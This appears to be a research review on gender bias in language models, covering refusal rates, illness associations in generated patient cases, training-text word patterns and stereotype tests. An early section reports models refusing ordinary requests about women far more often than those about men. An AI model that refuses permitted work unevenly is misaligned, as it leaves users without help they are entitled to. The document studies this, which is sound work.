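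Reporting bias may be a more ordinary explanation. People have more reason to write "men can get breast cancer" than "women can get breast cancer", because the first corrects a common misunderstanding and most readers already know the second. If training texts contain the sentence about men much more often, a model will have learned to continue "Men can" that way without needing a stereotype. But nobody has counted how often the two sentences occur in GPT-5's training text, and reporting bias alone doesn't obviously explain why the number of such completions for women is exactly zero. Three classifiers rated the breast cancer cluster as harmless on average.

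### Refusals, and which texts never appear

GPT-5 without the system prompt refused 1,152 of the requests about women (11.52%) and 59 of those about men (0.59%). The team doesn't break these refusals down by opening. If all the refusals about women had followed "Why are women so", GPT-5 would have refused that prompt more than half the time.

GPT-5 gave reasons in 967 of its refusals about women, and 58.4% of these named gender discrimination. It gave reasons in only 29 refusals about men, and 37.9% of these named it. Wyer and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 expected to write something discriminatory about women. It may instead have reacted to the wording of the prompt, since "Why are women so" sounds like the start of an insult. But "Why are men so" does too, so GPT-5 still appears to treat the two differently.

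Unequal refusals can distort comparisons of the remaining texts. If a model refuses the prompts that would have produced its worst texts about women, but not those about men, men will seem to fare worse. At GPT-5, women fared worse than men on HurtLex, and leaving out the refused prompts raised women's score by only 0.007. What GPT-5 would have written if it had not refused is unknown.

Other developers' models have also protected women more than men in some tests. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write jokes in which a man makes fun of a woman or the reverse. Half of the 80 requests were openly malicious and half mild.

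| Model | How much more often it refused jokes by a man about a woman |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 38.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 25.0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 21.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 6.3 points (could be chance) |

Much of the gap probably depends on the joke's target rather than its teller. Kim and colleagues compared these requests with ones that named no speaker. Adding a female speaker lowered refusals of jokes about men by only one to six points in four of the models, but by 16 in DeepSeek. Adding a male speaker to requests for jokes about women made no statistically significant difference to refusals in any model.

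The protection doesn't extend to every kind of request. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, sent three models 800 requests for hateful or demeaning text and changed only the group it was about. Among the five gender groups tested, the models refused requests about men and women least often, and generally refused those about transgender men and women most often. GPT-4o showed no significant difference between any of the gender groups, although it had a gap of 25 points on jokes. Perhaps it treats openly hateful requests alike and distinguishes more between groups when a request could be harmless.

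Neither of these studies measured violence, death or sickness, but they suggest that a chat model may write a grim text about a man and decline to write the same text about a woman. If so, a gap in harmful words could reflect rules about whom a model may insult rather than what it has learned about men.

### Has discrimination changed form?

Wyer and colleagues call their overall finding "harm laundering". They argue that safety training removed openly hateful text but left discrimination in a less visible form, and that the usual classifiers score the result as an improvement. Their evidence includes the missing clusters about rape, the breast cancer texts and a narrowing of topics for women. GPT-3's texts about women covered slightly more topics than its texts about men, but GPT-4's covered 110 topics for women and 190 for men.

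They also report that the regard gap tended to be larger in newer models, with a correlation of 0.55 between release date and gap size. But this measure ignores the gap's direction, so GPT-4's more negative regard for men counts as growing disparity in the same way as GPT-5's more negative regard for women. The correlation is also very uncertain because it is based on only 15 settings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.81.

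The team's own human check may be the strongest evidence against their reading. Annotators read 150 texts without knowing which model had written them. The sample included 62 texts that the sexism detector had flagged but Detoxify had rated clean, which is where hidden discrimination should appear. The annotators judged 76.9% of these texts from GPT-2 demeaning or stereotyping, compared with 69.2% from GPT-3, none from GPT-4 and 8.3% from GPT-5 without the system prompt.

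These percentages are consistent with samples of about a dozen texts per generation (10 of 13, 9 of 13 and 1 of 12), so they are rough. Still, the annotators found discrimination in the old models' texts that Detoxify had missed, and hardly any in the new models' texts. They also found nothing demeaning in the 23 texts they read from the breast cancer cluster. The team replies that the harm there lies in how topics are distributed between men and women, which no single text would show. That is possible, but the claim then depends on whether an uneven spread of harmless texts counts as discrimination.

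The team lists several other possible causes of the changes between generations:

- OpenAI may have trained later models on different text, with less violence in it.
- Later models learned to answer in helpful, structured prose, which changes their topics.
- Filters outside the model may have blocked some of the output.
- Larger and more capable models may write differently about any subject.

They argue against the first of these by pointing out that texts about "people" did not change in parallel with those about women. This isn't very persuasive, because texts about "people" never scored above 0.2% on the measure they use for the comparison, so the score had almost no room to fall.

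Comparing two versions of GPT-3 comes closer to isolating the effect of training. One was trained on example answers. The next was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they prefer. The regard gap fell from 0.084 to 0.019, so the additional training seems to have reduced it at that stage. But these are only two models, and OpenAI may have changed other things between them.

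In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test. They compared each open model before and after every stage of the training meant to make it more helpful and harmless, so little else differed. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, negative regard was 3.9 points more common for transgender and nonbinary people than for men and women before this training, and 13.1 points more common after two stages. But in three of the four models they tested, using only the second stage narrowed the gap. Such training can evidently widen or narrow these gaps. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison between men and women for violent completions.

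*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues, based on seven newer models, that models counter stereotypes in obvious tests and reproduce them in subtle ones, a claim much like harm laundering. Its figures for GPT-5.4-mini show almost the reverse. When the model was asked to choose between two groups for a position, it refused 22.9% of the prompts but picked the stereotypical option every time it answered. When it completed sentences, its answers were stereotypical 57% of the time. The study supports the narrower conclusion that results depend heavily on the task.

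GPT-5's results also depend on the system prompt. The share of texts about women that mentioned men was higher than the share of texts about men that mentioned women, by 40.9 points without the system prompt and 8.8 points with it. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) found that mentioning gender in a prompt, or phrasing the prompt as an instruction, tended to move six open models from "he" towards "they". Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often shifted or reversed the gender bias. Wyer and colleagues don't state whether their HurtLex shares for GPT-5 combine the two settings, so the reversal from men to women may be partly due to how they framed the task.

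The study's most important gap for the stereotype explanation is that it never counts violence, death and sickness separately for men. Its HurtLex shares combine crime words with insults and everything else on the list. The team also used a program that judges whether a text implies a given statement. The 32 statements included ones about links with criminality or violence, committing sexual violence and being a victim of it. Applying them to men would have separated men who commit sexual violence from men who suffer it. But the team applied them only to other identities that came up in the texts, such as Muslims or lesbians, and left out the words "men" and "women" because the prompts already contained them.

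## Which illnesses models connect with men and with women

A belief that men are violent doesn't explain why a model would describe them as sick, so the sickness part of the Slavic claim needs separate evidence. Several teams have tested models on specific illnesses, mostly because hospitals and medical schools might use the models. The models connect some illnesses with men and others with women, usually in the same direction as health statistics. Many also make most patients male whatever the disease, which is different from describing men as sick.

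### What health statistics would predict

*Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collects American figures for 20 diseases. Men make up 81% of people with HIV, 80% of those with syphilis and 61% of those with tuberculosis. Women make up 89% of people with lupus (a disease in which the immune system attacks the body), 74% of those with rheumatoid arthritis and 63% of those with major depression. Bacterial pneumonia and high blood pressure affect men and women almost equally.

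Such figures partly reflect who sees a doctor. Lin, Njoo and colleagues (2022), in *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models*, cite research suggesting that men seek help for mental illness less often than women, and that many men with a mental illness are never diagnosed.

Health surveys have long shown that women report more illness overall than men, even though men die younger. A model that matched these statistics would therefore describe women as sick slightly more often than men.

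### Comparing each illness after "a man" and "a woman"

Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, tested 16 open models with 60 million to 70 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families. Their prompt was "The person who is a man has ___". They replaced "a man" with "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" or "two-spirit" (a term that some Indigenous North Americans use). For each version, they recorded the probability of each of 110 illness terms, 70 physical and 40 mental.

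Like "My son is a ___", this prompt goes from the person to the trait. If a model's vocabulary split a term into several pieces, the team combined the probabilities of the pieces, so long words could count too. They then calculated a log ratio for each illness:

log ratio = log Pr(illness | gender term) − log Pr(illness | "a man").

If a model gives "depression" a probability of 0.004 after "a woman" and 0.002 after "a man", the log ratio is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If "stroke" has a probability of 0.001 after "a woman" and 0.002 after "a man", its log ratio is −0.69. An illness with a log ratio of zero is equally likely after both phrases.

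For transgender and gender-diverse terms, the ratios were consistently higher for mental illnesses than for physical ones. GPT-2 and RoBERTa showed the same pattern for "a woman", but T5, Llama and Mixtral (the larger Mistral model) did not. The newer and larger models therefore did not clearly connect women with mental illness and men with physical illness.

Some individual results look accidental. Hafner (2025) notes in *Do language models have an issue with gender?*, a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, that GPT-2 was more likely to complete the sentence with "coronavirus" for a man than for a genderqueer person. GPT-2's training text ends in 2017, before the Covid pandemic, so this can't reflect a learned association between men and Covid.

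The team compared every other gender term with "a man", so the ratios don't establish that the models connect men with physical illness. The ratios would look the same if texts about transgender people often discussed mental health and texts about men rarely mentioned illness at all. Psychiatric manuals classified gender variance as a disorder for decades, which gives writers an obvious reason to discuss transgender people and mental health together.

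The team mainly compares mental with physical illness, which doesn't establish whether illness of any kind is more likely after "a man" than after "a woman". Adding up the probabilities of all 110 terms after each phrase would help answer that. The division into mental and physical also hides some relevant differences. The mental terms include "antisocial personality" and "intermittent explosive disorder", which a model might connect with men because of violence, while the physical terms include "injuries".

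### Masked models, mental illness and who gets help

Lin and colleagues ran the test in the other direction, from illness to gender, on models that are now outdated. They hid the person in sentences such as "___ has depression" and added up the probabilities of male and female pronouns, nouns and first names separately. They used 11 mental conditions and, as a control, 11 physical ones such as cancer and pneumonia.

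Across all sentences about mental illness, RoBERTa filled the gap with a woman 32% of the time and a man 19% of the time. In sentences about receiving treatment, the figures were 34% and 19%. The table shows the results for sentences that only state a diagnosis. MentalRoBERTa had extra training on online posts about mental health, and ClinicalLongformer on hospital notes.

| Model | Mental illness, men / women | Physical illness, men / women |
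|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 20% / 32% | 23% / 22% |
| MentalRoBERTa | 20% / 21% | 25% / 20% |
| ClinicalLongformer | 10% / 7% | 7% / 9% |

RoBERTa's small difference for physical illness could be due to chance. MentalRoBERTa connected physical illness more with men, and ClinicalLongformer connected it more with women. Any link between men and physical illness therefore doesn't hold across models trained on different text.

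The team also adapted sentences from a psychological questionnaire about attitudes to people with mental illness. Some, such as "It is likely I would help a ___ with depression", express willingness to help. The sentences on avoidance express willingness to have contact, such as sharing a car every day, so a low figure for men means men are more likely to be avoided.

| Sentences | RoBERTa, men / women | MentalRoBERTa, men / women | ClinicalLongformer, men / women |
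|---|---|---|---|
| Help, mental illness | 7% / 11% | 4% / 10% | 5% / 9% |
| Help, physical illness | 5% / 4% | 4% / 5% | 6% / 9% |
| Contact, mental illness | 14% / 22% | 22% / 26% | 12% / 20% |
| Contact, physical illness | 21% / 17% | 30% / 22% | 11% / 13% |
| Danger, mental illness | 18% / 11% | 9% / 19% | 11% / 15% |
| Danger, physical illness | 14% / 7% | 12% / 16% | 11% / 16% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce a stigma in which people avoid men with mental illness and help them less. All three models chose women more often than men in the sentences about helping and contact. But some of the apparent stigma may reflect a stronger association between women and mental illness, since RoBERTa was about 1.5 times as likely to choose a woman as a man in these sentences and 1.7 times as likely in the other sentences about mental illness.

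The conclusion also doesn't hold for BERT, which the team ran as an additional check. In sentences about mental illness, BERT was more likely to choose men by 9 percentage points when the sentence was about help and by 29 when it was about contact.

RoBERTa's results for danger fit a familiar stereotype better. It gave words for men a higher probability than words for women in sentences such as "I feel a ___ with depression is dangerous", even when the illness was physical. The other two models gave words for women the higher probability. RoBERTa seems to have learned a link between men and danger that has little to do with illness.

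### Patients in cases that models write

In more recent studies, researchers ask models to write patient cases, then count how many of the patients are men. Like OpenAI's prompts about "the criminal", this method shows which sex a model assigns to people in a given role, not how often it describes men as ill.

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 made 97% of rheumatoid arthritis patients women, compared with about 66% in reality by the paper's estimate. The figures were 96% and 76% for multiple sclerosis, and 97% and 64% for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease.

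Huang and colleagues had seven open models write 140,000 patient records, 1,000 per disease for each model. The table compares men's share of real American patients with their share in the records from the largest model in each family. (A few records didn't state a sex.)

| Disease | Real patients | Llama 2, 13 billion | Qwen, 14 billion | Yi, 34 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus | 11% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
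| Rheumatoid arthritis | 26% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Major depression | 37% | 8% | 1% | 53% |
| Huntington's disease | 50% | 91% | 75% | 78% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 51% | 94% | 98% | 92% |
| High blood pressure | 52% | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| Colon cancer | 57% | 92% | 99% | 97% |
| Tuberculosis | 61% | 93% | 98% | 89% |

The models are mostly right about which sex gets an illness more often, but they greatly exaggerate the difference. This needn't involve a stereotype. If 52% of patients with a disease are male and a model almost always makes the patient the more common sex, almost all the patients it writes about will be male.

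*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence for this mechanism. The researchers collected 36,000 cases covering 18 conditions from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Both models consistently exaggerated the share of whichever sex has the condition more often. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included phrases such as "more prevalent in" but no percentages.

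This can't be the whole explanation, though. Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, affects men and women equally, yet all three large models made at least three quarters of the patients men. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, found that GPT-4 made 90% of heart failure patients men, although about half of real patients are men. The newer GPT-4o made 93% of heart attack patients men, compared with about 61% in reality.

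The clearest counterexample comes from China, where most people with high blood pressure are women. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, compared cases from three Chinese models with national surveys. In cases from Baidu's model Ernie, 79% of patients with high blood pressure were men, when the real figure was 42%. If Ernie had always used the more common sex, all of these patients would have been women.

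Many models seem to make patients male by default, unless the disease is strongly associated with women. In *Assessing large language model performance related to aging in genetic conditions*, a model with 70 billion parameters generated about seven boys for every girl when writing cases of genetic disease. Leaving out conditions that mainly affect one sex made no significant difference. But when the researchers added background information to the prompt, the model's adult patients included more women than men.

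In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) asked two OpenAI models to generate 250 British patients each, without naming a disease. Men made up 64.7% of the patients from GPT-3.5 and 92.8% of those from a small version of GPT-4.

This may not show that the models connect men with sickness. Of the small GPT-4 model's 250 patients, 186 were named John and none was older than 56, although illness becomes more common with age. The model seems to have reused a stock character. It may also make men the default in any role, but nobody tested this by asking it for 250 customers or neighbours.

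### When models guess the patient's sex

The preference for men weakens or reverses when models read a case instead of writing one. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave four chat models 50 cases whose symptoms did not indicate the patient's sex, and required them to answer "male" or "female". ChatGPT chose female 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 59% and Gemini 36%. The study used older versions of all four models.

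All four models guessed that every psychiatric and rheumatology patient was female and every cardiology and urology patient was male. These results may rest on only a few cases, since the 50 cases covered 44 specialties and most specialties can have had only one or two. Each model saw each case ten times. When the team allowed the models to decline to guess, ChatGPT always declined and the others declined in 58% to 84% of cases.

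Newer models still treat men and women differently when the sex is stated, sometimes because of real differences in disease rates. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) presented Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini with male and female patients who had identical neurological symptoms. The models judged young women's cases less urgent because they favoured a diagnosis of raised pressure around the brain, which is more common in young women. The difference disappeared at age 65, as expected from real disease rates. The advice was still poor, because the condition can cause permanent loss of sight and needs urgent attention in anyone.

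Krieger and colleagues found a difference that looks more like a stereotype. They took 50 real notes about heart patients, changed only the sex, and asked GPT-4o for likely diagnoses. The correct diagnosis ranked significantly lower for women in eight cases and for men in three. In four of these 11 cases, GPT-4o also ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for women. Doctors have a documented history of mistaking women's heart symptoms for anxiety, so the model may have learned this pattern from medical writing.

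### How far the training text explains the results

Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeds of Stereotypes*, searched a large public collection of training text for the names of 18 diseases and counted the male and female words near them. In passages of 100 words, 56% of the gendered words were male. This fits the idea that people write more about male patients, but the team compared the figure with men's share of the population, not with the share of gendered words that are male in other writing. If male words are also more common than female words in writing generally, the 56% is not evidence of a pattern specific to illness.

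The counts also don't explain the gender models give patients with some diseases. Female words appeared near rheumatoid arthritis less often than women's share of real patients would suggest, yet GPT-4 made nearly all its patients with the disease women. A few explicit statements that the disease is more common in women may influence a model more than thousands of passing mentions of patients.

Ahsan and colleagues looked for where the model OLMo represents a patient's sex. They took the internal values that OLMo produced for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male", amplified them, and inserted them where it was processing the name of a disease. OLMo then made all the patients with multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis men. Values taken from "prostate cancer" also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about people such as nurses and secretaries. OLMo therefore seems to attach a general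 marker for sex to the names of diseases, which it could do without associating men with illness more broadly.

### Whether "sick" fits a stereotype or the statistics

A general link between men and sickness matches neither a well-known stereotype nor the health statistics. The closest popular idea is probably "man flu", a joke that men exaggerate minor illnesses, which is different from believing that they are sickly. None of these teams asked people whether they think of men as sick, so a less familiar stereotype can't be ruled out.

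The statistics can justify connecting men with HIV or tuberculosis, but not with the word "sick", because it doesn't name a specific disease and women report more illness overall. GPT-5's texts about men and breast cancer don't fit the statistics either.

A male default might help explain why "sick" appears in completions about men if the training text contains many descriptions of male patients. It is a less convincing explanation for "My son is a ___", because the prompt already states the person's sex. The Czech result could also come from the masculine form of the adjective or from chance, since the published example is a single word.

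Mental illness is the only broad kind of sickness for which these studies report both a recognised gender stereotype and a matching difference in diagnoses. It is stereotypically associated with women, and women are diagnosed with it more often. If that association drove the completions, "sick" should appear more often after "my daughter" than after "my son".

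## Violence, death and sickness in the texts people write about men and women

If a model links men with violence, death or sickness, the link most likely comes from its training text. Fiction, news and web pages all treat men and women differently. Words about violence are usually associated more with men, and words about illness more with women. Few researchers have studied words about death.

### From sentences to probabilities

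In training, a model repeatedly predicts words from real texts. If one text contains "My son is a teacher", the model has to predict the word after "My son is a". The training program then calculates a penalty,

loss = −log Pr(the word that was really there),

and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the penalty smaller. If the model gave "teacher" a probability of 0.10, the loss is 2.3, using natural logarithms. At 0.20 it would be 1.6.

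The probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of one word lowers that of others. Suppose the opening occurs 1,000 times, followed by "teacher" 90 times and "murderer" 30 times. The average loss is smallest when the model gives these words probabilities of 0.09 and 0.03. Training therefore pushes the probabilities towards the frequencies in the text.

Real texts rarely repeat one opening that often, so the model also has to draw on similar sentences, such as "His son was a murderer" or "The man is a murderer". News about strangers can therefore affect a completion about somebody's son.

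The training loss depends only on which word appears in the text, not on why somebody wrote it. The table shows three invented collections of text, each with 900 sentences that call a man a murderer and 100 that call a woman one.

| | Events | Reporting habits | Prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real murderers, men / women | 90 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 10 / 10 |
| Sentences about each one, men / women | 10 / 10 | 18 / 2 | 10 / 10 |
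| Sentences accusing innocent people, men / women | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 800 / 0 |
| All sentences, men / women | 900 / 100 | 900 / 100 | 900 / 100 |

A model that learned only from frequency would learn the same nine-to-one ratio from all three. Real texts contain other clues, such as the difference in style between a court report and a rant about men, and a large model may learn to tell them apart. But "My son is a" is too short to contain such clues, so the completion mixes the sources.

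Researchers who count words in the training text face a similar problem. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor", which a simple count would treat as evidence of a male doctor. Similarly, "He caught the murderer" would add to the link between men and murder.

### Amateur fiction: violent men and sick women

Fiction writers decide who kills and who falls ill, so the patterns in their stories don't have to match real events. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein, 2016) analysed 1.8 billion words of English from Wattpad, a site where amateurs publish stories. The sample contained about 600,000 stories by more than 500,000 writers, in 20 genres.

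The team used a program that analyses grammar to find every verb whose subject was "he" or "she", and adjectives attached to male or female characters, as in "the upset mother". This produced 42 million actions and 4.3 million descriptions.

The team then sorted words into 16 categories, such as violent and weak, based on stereotypes that earlier research had found in television, films and social media. Paid online workers rated how strongly each of the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives related to each category. Each word had three raters, and the team put it in a category if most of them considered it related.

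Male pronouns were 1.24 times as common as female ones, so the team adjusted for how often each gender appeared. The odds ratios below compare the adjusted averages. A ratio of 1.10 means the words were about 10% more common for that gender.

| Words | More common for | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All violent words | Men | 1.10 |
| "kill" | Men | 1.5 |
| "beat" | Men | 2.0 |
| "abuse" | Men | 4.4 |
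| All words for weakness | Women | 1.73 |
| "sick" | Women | 1.8 |
| "faint" | Women | 3.2 |

The violence result fits the stereotype explanation. The verbs have "he" or "she" as their subject, so they mostly show who commits the violence. Male and female writers also used almost the same patterns, with a correlation of 0.98 between their odds ratios across the verbs and adjectives. Both groups therefore seem to share the convention of portraying men as violent.

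But the overall gap is small, and even the ratio for "kill" is far below the roughly nine-to-one ratio of men to women among homicide suspects. This may be partly because people use "kill" loosely, as in "She will kill me if I'm late". Writers who knew that most killers are men could produce a gap of this size without holding any exaggerated belief about men.

Readers' tastes may matter too. Violent male characters predicted a high story rating about twice as strongly as violent female characters did (coefficients of 0.92 and 0.46 in the team's statistical model). If readers give higher ratings to stories with violent men, writers have a reason to create more of these characters. This is a form of selective writing, although the events are fictional.

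The sickness result counts against stereotypes as the explanation for more sickness in completions about men. These writers portrayed women as sick, faint and "fragile", which fits a stereotype of weak women. Some uses of "sick", as in "sick of him", have nothing to do with illness, but there is no obvious reason they would hide a strong link between men and illness.

The 16 categories don't include death. Fast and colleagues note that a simple count of deaths could mislead, because a woman who dies after leading a rebellion is a different kind of character from a submissive beauty who dies. The closest word in their results is "suicidal", which was 3.1 times as common for women. In most countries more men than women die by suicide, so the stories don't match the death statistics, although "suicidal" describes a state of mind rather than a death.

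### Where the themes fall in word embeddings

Other researchers have looked for the same patterns in web pages, news and speech, using word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns it from the words that appear nearby, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. To compare two words, researchers treat their lists as arrows and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

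Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, used embeddings that a program called GloVe had learned from 840 billion words and word pieces of web text. They compared each word with eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and eight male ones:

effect size = (mean similarity to female words − mean similarity to male words) / standard deviation of all 16 similarities.

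If a word had an average similarity of 0.20 to the female words and 0.23 to the male ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05, its effect size would be −0.6, which counts as a medium lean towards men.

For each gender, the team took the 1,000 most frequent words associated with that gender at an effect size of at least 0.5, and used a program to sort them into 11 clusters. One male cluster, which they named "War and Violence", includes "army", "battle", "kill", "soldier" and "terror". A female cluster, "Health and Relationships", includes "allergy" and "diabetes" along with "babies" and "marriage". None of the 22 cluster names refers to death.

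Two of the female clusters consist of obscene and sexual words, including "slut" and "whore". This fits the word-list studies in which women scored higher than men.

News text shows a similar pattern for violence. *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities* (2020) found that power, violence, religion and sports were the most frequent themes among words closer to men in embeddings from Google News. Themes among words closer to women included physical appearance and relationships.

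These clusters don't show who does what to whom. "Kill" can be close to "he" because men kill or because men are killed. Most soldiers are men, so a cluster of military words could reflect that fact without anyone thinking of men as brutal.

A word such as "cruel" is better evidence of a stereotype because it describes a person's character. In *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) measured how 170 traits were associated with men and women in more than 65 million words of English conversations, books, films and television. "Cruel" and "aggressive" were associated more with men, and "depressed" more with women. But most of the individual associations were not statistically significant, and none of the traits concerned death or bodily illness.

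The team also found that good words were closer to women and bad words closer to men, which matches a known tendency to see women more positively. This could raise the number of harsh words in completions about men even if writers had no particular belief about violence. But the tendency seems weak in web text, where Caliskan and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.09 between how pleasant a word is and how strongly it leans towards women.

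One small result on death comes from *Gender Inequality in English Textbooks Around the World* (2025), which measured how far nine words were from groups of male and female words. "Death" was slightly closer to the male group, at a distance of 0.79 compared with 0.83. "Violence" was almost equally far from both, at 0.86 and 0.87. A difference of 0.04 for a single word is weak evidence, and the textbooks' choice of historical figures could easily produce it.

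Word embeddings can make common words look male. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found that, in GloVe, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words tend to have male scores and rarer words female ones, though their meanings give no reason to expect this. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) found that a difference in how often "he" occurred in the texts could by itself reverse how words ranked by gender. "Kill" and "death" are common, so part of their lean towards men could be an artefact of their frequency. The fiction study doesn't have this problem, because it counted verbs and adjectives directly and adjusted for the number of male and female characters.

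### "Dead" and "murderer" in words about politicians

*Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models* (Stańczak, Ray Choudhury and colleagues, 2023), which Stańczak summarised in her thesis, tested what trained models produce, so it can show whether these patterns in text also appear in the models' output. The researchers put a gap next to each politician's name and kept the adjectives and verbs that the models ranked highest. They reduced every word to its dictionary form so that masculine and feminine endings couldn't create a difference.

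One of their measures was pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log [Pr(word | gender) / Pr(word)],

which is above zero if a word is more common for one gender than it is overall. In the English models, "divorced" scored 1.5 for women and −2.4 for men. With natural logarithms, that makes it about 50 times as likely for a female politician as for a male one.

Nothing similar happened with "dead". In the multilingual models it leaned towards men, but weakly, and the models still often used it for women. The team's Spanish results come from a related measure that also sorts words by sentiment, and they include words for all three themes:

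| Spanish word | Meaning | Among the top words for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *muerto* | dead | Men | 0.9 |
| *enterrado* | buried | Men | 0.6 |
| *enfermo* | sick | Men | 0.9 |
| *cruel* | cruel | Men | 1.0 |
| *asesino* | murderer, murderous | Women | 1.8 |

A higher score means the word is more strongly associated with that gender. The word for "murderer" is on the women's list, the opposite of what one would expect from a stereotype of violent men. Its score is typical of the top words for women, which all scored between 1.8 and 2.2. In other languages, the verbs associated with men included "arrest" (Russian) and "sentence" (Chinese). These verbs fit a link between men and crime, but politicians are arrested for corruption and dissent as well as for violence.

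The Spanish list connects men with both death and sickness, so it is closer to the claim about the Czech and Slovak models than most of the evidence from texts, but it covers only one language.

The word "dead" also has a simple explanation. For most of history, few women held political office, so a larger share of the male politicians on record are probably dead. Stańczak and colleagues compared politicians born before and after the baby boom and found no significant patterns, but they were looking for gender bias in general. A more direct test would compare male and female politicians born in the same decade. If "dead" were still associated more with the men, their ages couldn't be the reason.

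### Who gets written about

The number of men in a text doesn't by itself make "dead" more likely after "he". Suppose an encyclopedia has entries on 800 men and 200 women, and half of each group is dead. It would describe four times as many dead men as dead women, but a model trained on it should not assign death a higher probability for a man. If instead 60% of the men and 40% of the women were dead, death would be 1.5 times as likely for a man. The second case requires men to make up a larger share of the historical figures than of the living ones.

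Men outnumber women by about four to one in the data on politicians, which came from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. Stańczak and colleagues also cite research showing that a smaller percentage of notable women than notable men have their own Wikipedia page, and that the women's pages are less extensive.

Fast and colleagues also cite a study which found that Wikipedia's biographies of women disproportionately discussed romantic relationships and family. If more of the text about women concerns marriage, a smaller share is left for careers, wars and deaths. Death could therefore be relatively more common in text about men, although the study did not measure that.

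*Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Learning Data Sets* (2020) examined words for vice in the *Guardian*. The words associated with women reflected media discussion of sexual violence, while those associated with men were mostly judgments of their character. A model trained on such reporting could link women with violence because women suffer it. This may be one reason NorBERT, which was trained on newspapers and Wikipedia, produced more crime words for women than for men. NorBERT's result doesn't contradict the Google News result, because violence in general includes war, and most people in stories about war are men.

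None of these studies counted killers and victims separately in crime reports, and none examined obituaries, the obvious place to look for differences in how people write about men's and women's deaths.

Writers also tend to treat men as the default kind of person. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* used embeddings trained on 630 billion words of web text. Words for people in general, such as "individual" and "humanity", appeared in contexts more like those of words for men than words for women. This default may help explain why 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words leaned towards men in the embeddings Caliskan and colleagues studied, although the distortion from word frequency probably accounts for some of that.

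In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) measured the gender lean of about 103,000 English words and phrases in 12 language models. More abstract terms leaned more towards men (the average correlation between concreteness and a male lean was −0.17). They also collected more than 11 million images from Google searches for ordinary words, and about 67% of the faces in them were male.

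The study's results for grammar are relevant, although it is not about violence, death or illness. Verbs leaned towards men, so "kill" may lean that way partly because it is a verb. Nouns for events and states did not, even though they are abstract, so the bias towards men in abstract words doesn't explain why "death" or "violence" would lean towards men.

The male default might also affect prompts that state the gender. Writers may mention that somebody is a woman mostly when it matters to the subject, as with pregnancy, sexism or looks, but use "man" in sentences about anything that can happen to a person, including being shot or falling ill. If so, words about violence, death and sickness would be more common after "man" even if nobody thought of men as violent or sickly.

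Czert's low score for neutral subjects, such as "person", is evidence against this as the main cause in Czech.

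## Tests that start from a named stereotype: anger, toughness and weakness

If a stereotype of violent men causes the harmful completions, models should also show it when researchers test for it directly. Researchers have mostly found that models do link men with toughness, anger and aggressiveness. In most languages, though, models hardly show the matching stereotype that women are weak. This matters for the stereotype explanation because one of the main tests counts being assaulted as a form of weakness.

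### How GEST reveals the gender a model assumes

*Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* introduces GEST, a test that Pikuliak and colleagues built to cover Czech, Slovak and Polish as well as English. The team interviewed five gender experts, collected more than 100 stereotypes from earlier research and grouped them into 16, seven about women and nine about men. Professional translators then wrote sentences to fit each one. After checks, 3,565 sentences remained, all in the first person.

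Each sentence is neutral in English but reveals the speaker's gender in Slovak. "I am emotional" is *Som emotívny* if a man says it and *Som emotívna* if a woman does. Some verbs work the same way, so "I had to" is *musel som* for a man and *musela som* for a woman. To test a masked model, the team hid the gendered word and compared the probabilities of its two forms:

ratio = Pr(masculine form) / Pr(feminine form).

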